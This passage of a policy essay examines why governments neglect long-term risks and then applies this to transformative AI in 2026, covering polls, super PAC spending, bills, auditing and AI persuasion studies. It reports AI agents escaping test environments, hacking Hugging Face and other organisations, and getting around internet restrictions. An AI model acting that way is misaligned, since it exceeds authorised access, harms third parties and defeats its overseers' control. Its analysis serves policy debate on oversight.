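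The committee did not cause all of that progress. British emissions were already falling before 2008 as gas replaced coal, and the financial crisis made the first cap easy to meet. But the arrangement has a clear advantage over the Welsh law, because it is easier to check whether emissions are below a cap than whether a council has properly considered the long term.

Even this committee depends on political support. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously in 2008, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. If her party wins an election and keeps that promise, the committee could lose its powers, as Hungary's ombudsman did.

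### Who speaks for people who don't exist yet?

Nobody elected these spokesmen for future generations, and the people they claim to represent cannot correct or dismiss them. Suppose a government wants to build a nuclear power station. One commissioner might oppose it because of the waste, while another might support it because it limits warming. Both could sincerely claim to speak for people born in 2150, but the government would be hearing the views of two people alive today.

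Caney, by contrast, sees a democratic problem in leaving future people without a say in decisions that affect them, since giving affected people a say is part of what makes democracy attractive. A spokesman is a poor substitute for a vote but may be better than no representation. Courts often appoint guardians for young children on similar grounds. The case is strongest for interests that nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding skin cancer, because we can know that people in 2150 will share them too.

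Binding later governments raises another difficulty, because today's majority may be wrong. In 2009, Germany wrote a strict limit on public borrowing into its constitution, partly to spare later generations from debt. By the early 2020s, many economists blamed the limit for crumbling bridges and unreliable railways, which later generations would also inherit. Parliament needed a two-thirds majority to loosen the limit in 2025.

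Doing nothing can limit later governments' choices even more. Some CFCs last in the atmosphere for a century or more, and later governments cannot simply remove them. A temporary limit on a chemical is easier to reverse than the damage the chemical causes. This argument supports rules against irreversible harm, but not giving present majorities control over taxes or spending a hundred years from now.

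### Proposals for reform

The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose four reforms in Cargill and John's essay collection *The Long View* (2021). Three are advisory because John and MacAskill think the Hungarian and Israeli bodies show that stronger bodies are too partisan to survive a change of government.

One proposal would start with independent research offices inside governments to study long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. The US Congress created a similar office, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. Congress closed it in 1995, even though it had produced about 750 studies and 91 per cent of congressional staff in a 1990 survey had found its reports useful or very useful. Such an office raises few democratic objections because it makes no decisions, but legislators can abolish it in a single budget.

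John and MacAskill would also require a "posterity impact statement" for any proposed law with significant effects beyond the next few years. In a mild version, a politician who ignored a forecast of harm would only be embarrassed. In a stricter one, legislators would have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. A British bill would have required public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead. In *Representing future generations*, a talk on the same proposals, John objects to fixed periods because politicians could push the costs just past them.

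John acknowledges that such statements could slow governments down, and experience with environmental reviews suggests the danger is serious. Between 2010 and 2018, full environmental impact statements for US federal projects took an average of four and a half years. A similar requirement for posterity could delay projects that later generations need, such as a flood barrier or a power line for wind farms. Exempting small projects and setting a deadline for each statement would reduce the problem.

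Their third proposal is a permanent assembly of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens who would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve about two years at a legislator's salary, could call on experts, and would not need to win elections or raise money. Ireland's citizens' assembly, which worked in much the same way on other subjects, helped bring about the 2018 referendum that ended the country's constitutional ban on abortion. An assembly partly answers the objection about unelected spokesmen, because its members resemble the public. But they still cannot ask unborn people what they want, and a government can ignore their advice.

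The fourth idea is much more radical, and John and MacAskill present it as speculative. One house of parliament would represent people alive today, and a second, mostly chosen by lot, would represent everyone who comes later. Both would have to approve each law. The pensions of second-house members would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later, and in one version their successors would set the amount.

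Both democratic objections apply most strongly to this plan. Its members could block an elected majority without ever facing voters, and a bad decision could stand until both houses agreed to change it. The pensions might not help much. If successors set the amount, members could gain more by pleasing the next generation of members than by helping people two centuries from now. If the amount depends on targets, someone has to choose them now, and Germany's borrowing limit shows that a target that looks sensible at first can work badly later.

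Founders Pledge, which advises donors, supports this kind of work in its *Longtermist institutional reform report* but admits that the value of broad political reforms is very hard to establish. Governments could learn more by introducing the cheaper reforms in stages. If half of a country's ministries, chosen at random, had to start publishing posterity statements five years before the rest, researchers could compare how often ministries in each group cut maintenance budgets or missed their own long-term targets.

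## Do the same causes delay preparation for transformative AI?

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The two dangers that get the most attention are that people could use such systems to do great harm and that the systems could act in ways nobody can control. In 2026, companies, voters and governments had to decide how much to do about these dangers, so each of the five proposed causes of neglect can be checked against recent events. The record covers only a year or two, and most of it comes from the United States.

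### Widespread concern, middling priority

Many Americans worry about AI, which suggests that people do not simply fail to respond to large, abstract dangers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 54 per cent of Republicans.

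People gave AI less priority when they thought about their vote. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that, before the November congressional elections, 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their choice, compared with 84 per cent for the economy. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just above the size of government and climate policy. Similarly, most Americans agreed that preventing human extinction should be the very highest priority, but then ranked it sixth of eight.

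The issue looked bigger on election day. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. Other accounts say the question asked about AI as well as data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In addition, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their own community. Many people dislike data centres because they expect higher electricity bills, and they can object on those grounds without having any opinion on whether AI might escape human control.

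The election results therefore fit the psychological explanation better than they first appear to, because people reacted strongly to a harm that was nearby, visible and imminent. Even fears about AI itself tend towards familiar dangers. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. AI "harming the political process" came third among all American fears in a Chapman University survey from the spring, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

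Congress seems to have followed the same order. Within a week of the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the energy costs of data centres, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports. By early December, bills on the safety of the most advanced models had only been drafted or introduced. Permit reform has supporters who don't care about AI, so this evidence is only suggestive. But public support for safety rules is plainly high enough that a lack of it cannot be what is delaying them.

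### Rivals as a reason not to stop

An AI company that pauses development bears all the losses from pausing, while its rivals share in any safety it creates and may take its customers. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

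This is a clear example of the free-riding problem, because the company says it takes the danger seriously and gave its rivals as the reason for not promising more. Its reasoning has some merit, since a pause could make everyone less safe if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead.

The US government reasons in a similar way about China. President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and in September he said the country would not be "putting on brakes". In a survey described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans also said the United States must develop AI faster than China, although many of them wanted development to slow down.

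Rivalry with China may not be the only reason. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump also sees the industry as driving the stock market. A government with that motive might refuse to slow down even if China offered to slow down too. The free-riding explanation would be stronger if American officials named the terms on which they would accept a joint limit.

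### Companies that stopped anyway

Several events in 2026 suggest otherwise. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and error) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after another agent got around restrictions on internet access.

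*Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, and postponed its stock market listing. Anthropic found that its models had breached three real organisations during tests, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Neither company waited for its rivals to stop first, and the delays must have been expensive. But as with carbon prices, the test is whether the companies did more than their own interest required. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had good selfish reasons to hold back such a model, because it would be a poor product and a customer could sue if it broke into their systems. The pauses are weaker evidence of what a company would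 do with a model that served its customers well but added a small chance of a catastrophe whose losses would fall mostly on others.

The developers have at least started to make offers to one another. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would match the promise. Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than a long pause, so the promises are weak evidence that the companies would make large ones. They could still help, because a later agreement to slow down would achieve little if nobody could check who was keeping it.

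### Money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, American political groups that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation in 2026. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
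|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Backers include | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Mancur Olson's theory would predict that the industry's opponents could not raise this kind of money, because the benefits of safer AI are spread across so many people. Public First raised it with the backing of Anthropic, a rich company with a large stake of its own. This is more a contest between two concentrated interests than a victory for the public, and Anthropic might gain if new rules burdened its competitors more than itself.

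Wins and losses are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, but it probably covers a different set of races. In South Carolina, a Republican senator lost despite more than $4 million in support, in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

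In June, Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost the primary that mattered most for AI law. Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him. Public First had spent $15 million for him, so money alone can't explain his defeat, but other legislators will have noticed it. The attack also hurt the industry, as Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. In November, the legislators who wrote Colorado's and California's AI laws both won seats in the House of Representatives.

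Opponents of a law do not need to win many elections, because they have to stop a bill only once, in either house of Congress or at the president's desk, while its supporters have to succeed at every stage. Even a candidate they spend money to elect may not help them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

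### Do elections reward preparing for AI?

*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the elections. The approaching elections delayed legislation, as one would expect if politicians avoid trouble before polling day, but a crowded calendar would also have delayed it.

The election results favoured restrictions on data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, though other trackers count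 the measures differently. Nobody can say how many votes the issue changed, because Democrats did well almost everywhere and voters cared more about the economy, petrol prices and corruption.

These results do not show that voters will reward policy investments in AI safety. A ban on a local data centre gives residents what they want immediately and costs most of them little. An outside test of a new model, like a levee, costs money now, and if it works, voters do not see the harm it prevented.

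Politicians' beliefs about voters may have changed. State legislators used to underestimate how much voters cared about disaster preparedness. On AI, politicians could now make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much voters care about safety. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they fear the industry's spending, according to a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit. A legislator who thinks this way has a reason to vote for safety rules even if voters are angry about their electricity bills rather than AI's risks.

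### A voluntary accord and slow institutions

The main federal response so far is an accord that Trump signed at the White House in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to have both internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has described what he wants as "self-policing", the Associated Press reports. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire their external auditors. No law penalises a company that hires a weak auditor or ignores a critical report.

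Congress has been discussing AI rules since at least 2023, when Senate Democrats formed a working group. Senator John Hickenlooper admitted in November that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything," according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. He wants a special committee to bring work on AI together. But when House leaders considered something similar, some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their own areas, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Chairs would have this motive even if every voter wanted action and no company opposed it.

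The new Congress will have at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all supported a safety bill, they would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to end debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Some Republicans are interested. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk.

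By early December, there were three serious bills on advanced AI, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the three would override stricter state laws, though a September Senate draft would have (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The industry has wanted such an override for years, so its absence suggests that the industry has lost some influence.

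States have moved faster, and California, New York and Illinois have all passed AI laws. California's law, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027. The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

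The European Union has postponed part of its AI Act, but this is poor evidence that Europe neglects catastrophic AI risks in particular. A law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of duties for "high-risk" uses from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies had lobbied for a delay, but the technical standards they needed in order to comply were also not ready. The postponed duties mostly concern uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices. Separate rules that require developers of the most powerful general models to assess catastrophic risks have applied since August 2025.

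### What the Hugging Face breach changed

The July breach had most of the features of a focusing event. It was sudden, the public and policymakers learned of it within days of each other, and it suggested that much worse could happen. But it did much less damage than an earthquake or a pandemic, so fewer people had a personal reason to remember it.

The breach's effect on public opinion is hard to isolate. In September, Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The breach may have mattered more to people who already worked on policy. The accord, the training pauses, the three bills and a cross-party House caucus on AI safety all came after it. The caucus already has more than two dozen members, who plan to assess future incidents and tell Congress what caused them.

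Few of these responses would last if people lost interest. Companies can leave the accord or end a training pause when they choose, and a caucus can stop meeting. California passed its school-building law one month after the Long Beach earthquake, while Congress had passed no law on advanced AI almost five months after the breach. The existing binding rules, in California and New York, predate the breach. Attention to past disasters usually fades, but further incidents could keep people's attention on the breach, just as later earthquakes maintained support for the school-building law.

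### How AI differs from the earlier cases

No one can yet guarantee that a highly capable AI system will do what its developers intend. By contrast, engineers in 1933 could list what a safe school needed, and doctors know which pills lower blood pressure. Known partial measures for AI safety, such as outside testing and incident reports, can go unused, but the rest of the problem is a shortage of research.

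The harm may also be years away rather than decades, though forecasts differ enormously. The table gives four forecasts from 2026. Metaculus is a public forecasting site, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | AI builds its own successor without human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
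| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| AI experts | Same as above | 2050 |

The last two dates are medians and assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the experts thought 80 per cent likely. None of the events exactly matches transformative AI, and some of the spread comes from differences in definition. Clark's company also benefits if people believe its technology is powerful. But the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

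Which explanations of neglect apply to transformative AI depends on when it arrives. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, a loss three years away keeps 82 per cent of its value, while a loss in 2050 keeps only about 20 per cent. Someone who accepts the fast forecasts therefore cannot use discounting to justify inaction. Slow institutions, however, matter most if those forecasts are right. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in the middle of 2027, most of it would take effect around the end of 2028. Clark thinks AI will more likely than not have built its own successor by then.

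As in the ozone case, a few companies make most of the important decisions about AI. A handful of developers train the most advanced models, and they depend on chips from even fewer suppliers. This should make an agreement easier than it has been for fossil fuels. But the CFC producers were close to having substitutes and gave up little profit, while AI developers have no safe substitute to sell and hope to earn enormous sums. Chinese companies also publish capable models that anyone can download, and an American agreement would not bind those companies.

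Delaying AI could also cause deaths, because its benefits could be very large. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, so that a one-year delay would mean a million more deaths. If we weigh those deaths only against the chance that all eight billion people alive today die, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered that chance by more than 0.0125 percentage points. The AI specialists whom the Lancet Commission cited put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, so a year of safety work would need to remove more than 1/240 of it. The other forecasters put the risk at 0.4 per cent, so the year's work would need to remove more than 1/32 of it. Either reduction could be achievable, but only if researchers know how to use the time.

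Estimates of the danger vary as much as estimates of the timing. The Associated Press reports that Amodei has said there is a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", a phrase that may include many outcomes short of extinction.

### The case for waiting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act before the evidence is clear, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave people unprotected. AI capabilities change faster than researchers can gather good evidence about the risks.

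California's law illustrates the first danger. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model below that threshold. EU lawmakers also set dates for duties before the standards existed, and later postponed them. Rules can also favour the largest companies, which can best afford to comply.

Some sceptics go further and think the danger itself is overstated. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, are not a viable route to human-level intelligence. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, because organisations take decades to reorganise around a new technology. A slow spread would give societies time to learn from smaller failures.

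The events of 2026 weaken part of this view. AI agents broke into real organisations during tests, before any business had reorganised itself around them. These agents were far less capable than the systems that most worry experts. Slow adoption therefore protects society only against some kinds of harm. A sceptic can fairly answer that a break-in is far from a catastrophe and that the companies responded to it.

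Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if the delay does little damage. The sceptics and their critics disagree about whether it would, but both have reason to want better information. The FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three bills, would set up independent testing without binding federal safety standards. A government that is unsure about the danger could defend starting there and leaving licences for later. It would find it harder to defend having no national duty to report serious incidents, because reporting is a small burden and would help show whether the sceptics are right.

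## What can be prepared for transformative AI in advance, and could AI help?

A government that waits for better evidence about AI may have little time left to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They think this is more likely than not to happen this century and could begin within a decade.

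MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument starts from the supply of research. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while by their estimate the amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows more than twentyfold. At those rates, if AI now does 1 per cent as much research as people do, it would do about a fifth as much in a year and nearly four times as much in two years. The growth estimate is rough. More researchers also wouldn't make clinical trials shorter, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields which depend on slow experiments would speed up less.

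To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the century from 1925 running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Treaties take even longer to negotiate. Governments began work on the pandemic agreement in 2022 and hope to finish its annex in 2027. At ten times the usual pace, those five years would bring fifty years of new technology.

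### What can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave some hard decisions to later AI systems, which may be much better at them. If AI will soon find new drugs far faster than people can, searching by hand today helps only until then. They would also put off most work on technologies that will probably arrive late, such as machines that build objects atom by atom.

Other decisions can't wait for AI's help, because the danger may come first. AI that can help a small group seize control of a country may arrive before AI that can help prevent it, and a group that succeeded would control the later systems too. Institutions and treaties take years to set up, and officials need time to learn the subject. Early rules also tend to last. The Outer Space Treaty has barely changed in nearly sixty years, and today's norms on autonomous weapons could similarly end up governing much larger drone armies.

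Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country values resources by their square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good. A guaranteed fifth of the world's resources is then worth 0.45 to it, while a one-in-five chance of getting everything is worth 0.20, so it should sign an agreement to share. But once it has won, giving up a fifth lowers its value from 1 to 0.89, and it would rather keep everything. The agreement has to bind the winner when it is strongest, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such a promise credible is very hard.

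If AI develops more slowly than they expect, ordinary politics will have time for many of these decisions. They reply that much of the preparation would waste little if it turned out to be unnecessary. This is a good argument for some preparations, but each one has to be checked.

### Commitments with a trigger

A company that is unsure about a danger can promise to act if a test later reveals it. For example, it could promise not to release a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon until it has adequate safeguards. Until a model reaches that level, the company only has to design and run the tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing in advance on what would mark the start of very rapid progress, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise each step might seem too small to require a response.

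The developer pays for the tests and, if a model reaches the threshold, for the safeguards or the delay, but most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Such promises are therefore easier to make than to keep, like the council's plan to build its flood barrier next year.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below them. A year later, Anthropic tightened its security and filters for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. Anthropic kept its promise to tighten these protections but later dropped its promise to pause, which could have cost far more to keep. Companies also mostly run the tests themselves, so a company that wants to release a model has a reason to find that it falls just below the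 threshold.

A badly chosen trigger can make a promise useless. In 2017, the World Bank launched insurance that would pay out when an outbreak in poor countries met certain conditions. One condition was that at least 20 people had died in a second country, so the insurance paid nothing for an Ebola epidemic that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. It paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only after the virus had spread around the world.

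### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators could check whether a model has reached a threshold, but their independence depends on who pays them. In a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied auditors who measured factories' pollution. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and many auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

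The White House accord lets AI developers hire their own auditors, which resembles the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. A government could instead collect a fee from each developer and assign the auditors itself. Britain funds its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, with public money. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but they could do so only because the companies agreed.

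Outside tests of AI models would benefit the public most, but they would also help careful developers, who otherwise have no good way to prove that they are careful. Developers may still resist the tests because evaluators could leak trade secrets or publish results that delay a profitable model. Qualified evaluators are also scarce because AI companies compete to hire them. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour compulsory tests before release but think such tests would probably need international agreement, because otherwise they might only give an advantage to countries that don't require them.

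### Channels between governments

Telling another government about an accident costs almost nothing, and both sides benefit if the warning stops the harm from spreading or keeps either from mistaking the accident for an attack. The main obstacle is that a government may not want to admit what happened. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

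Other countries can detect radiation from a nuclear accident that a government tries to hide, just as air samples exposed the illegal production of CFCs. An AI system that escapes its developer's control may leave no sign abroad until it does damage there, so a channel for reporting AI incidents relies more on honesty than one for nuclear accidents. It also relies on companies telling their own governments first, so a national duty to report incidents would make it more useful.

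Countries can discourage others from reporting threats honestly by punishing those that do. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. Governments also ignore communication channels when relations are bad. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular contact between technical staff might survive such disputes better than a telephone line between ministers.

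### Would AI solve the older problems?

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. People who expect similar progress in other fields sometimes conclude that the best way to deal with climate change, disease and animal suffering is to build advanced AI. Whether they are right depends on what is keeping each problem from being solved.

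| Problem | Main obstacle | What AI could provide | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases with no good treatment | Missing knowledge | New drug candidates | Trials, and getting drugs to patients |
| High blood pressure | Diagnosis and follow-up | Help for busy clinics | Shortages of staff and supplies |
| Smoking | Addiction and industry opposition | Better help with quitting | Companies that profit from sales |
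| Existing coal plants | Low running costs | Cheaper clean power and storage | Long contracts and slow grid expansion |
| Oil exports | Exporters' losses from a transition | Cheaper substitutes for oil | Even larger losses for exporters |
| Caged hens | Free-riding and farmers' costs | Very little | The need for a law or company pledges |
| Other farmed animals | No substitute that matches meat on taste and price | Cheaper cultivated meat | Bans, and loyalty to ordinary meat |

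AI can help most where knowledge is missing. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Working out just one used to take months or years in the laboratory. But new treatments would face the same obstacles as the old ones. A better blood-pressure pill, for example, would not help people whose high blood pressure is undiagnosed.

A cheaper substitute can sometimes change what opponents want. If AI helped researchers cut the cost of new solar power by another third, solar would cost less than running the coal plant in the earlier example. The owner would then save money by shutting the plant down, at least during the day. But every improvement in electric vehicles makes an oil exporter's reserves less valuable and gives the exporter more reason to obstruct. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect that entrenched interests could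 limit the wealth that AI makes possible. The American bans on cultivated meat are a small example.

New knowledge can also make matters worse for animals. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that chickens raised for meat grow about four times as fast as they did in the 1950s, and that hens lay up to 300 eggs a year, compared with 10 to 15 for their wild ancestors. Breeders made these changes to lower costs, and a farm company could use AI for the same purpose. Ending the caging of hens doesn't require AI to invent anything.

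### Making distant risks feel close

AI might also help by changing how people think about risks. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories in which a distant danger affected their own lives. An AI system wrote an opening based on each participant's description of their circumstances, then suggested short continuations that the participant could accept or ignore.

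In the first experiment, with 1,007 adults, the personal stories were about cuts to science funding that left the participant waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. In the second, with 894 adults, they were about a cyberattack on satellites. For comparison, some participants read an expert-written story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much larger the effect of the personal stories was than that of each alternative, in standard deviations.

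| Outcome | Compared with expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the issue felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy support | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security: how close the issue felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: policy support | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The stories made both satellite security and science funding feel closer, but they clearly raised policy support only for satellite security. The exercise about broken glass on a path had a similarly weak effect on policy support. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which would fit the larger effects among people who knew little about it. The researchers measured everything immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effects last.

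A vivid story also doesn't show how likely the danger is. Ashkinaze and colleagues chose the 14-month wait, and some participants found it unbelievable. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use the system to make an invented danger feel just as personal as a real one.

### Persuasion, and who can use it

Ordinary conversation with AI can also change people's minds. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. In the first experiment, AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than a conversation about a neutral topic did, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters and 4.7 for ordinary people. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and had prepared for about eight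 hours.

AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and only tied with the debaters. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false.

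In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence. Most of these effects faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they found no effect on a new decision to donate.

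Most Americans already favour disaster preparedness, so more persuasion would not remove the main obstacle to it. AI might do more good by telling voters what their officials have done to prepare, because part of the problem seems to be that officials get too little credit for it.

Opponents of a measure can use the same tools. If AI cut the cost of the $5 million campaign in the earlier example to $50,000, a campaign for the rule would still cost 25,000 times the $2 that each member of the public stood to gain from it. A small charity could then afford one, which is an improvement, but the firms that opposed the rule could run a hundred campaigns for the $5 million that one used to cost.

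Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies that control the best models could gain power even if everyone had equal access, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Companies would probably be most tempted to do this in debates about AI regulation.

### AI as a mediator

A mediator looks for a position that a group can share instead of promoting one chosen in advance. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, with 5,734 participants. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election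 to select a statement. Members then criticise this statement, and the system revises it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and that their views moved closer together. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that the system at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but tended to give minorities too much weight after the criticism.

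Later experiments suggest that AI helps most when a group needs to pool facts. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the group had to combine it to identify the best candidate. In some groups, an AI system that did not know the answer summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and questioned hasty agreement. With its help, 56.5 per cent of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6 per cent without it. Government agencies that each hold part of the evidence about a threat face a similar problem.

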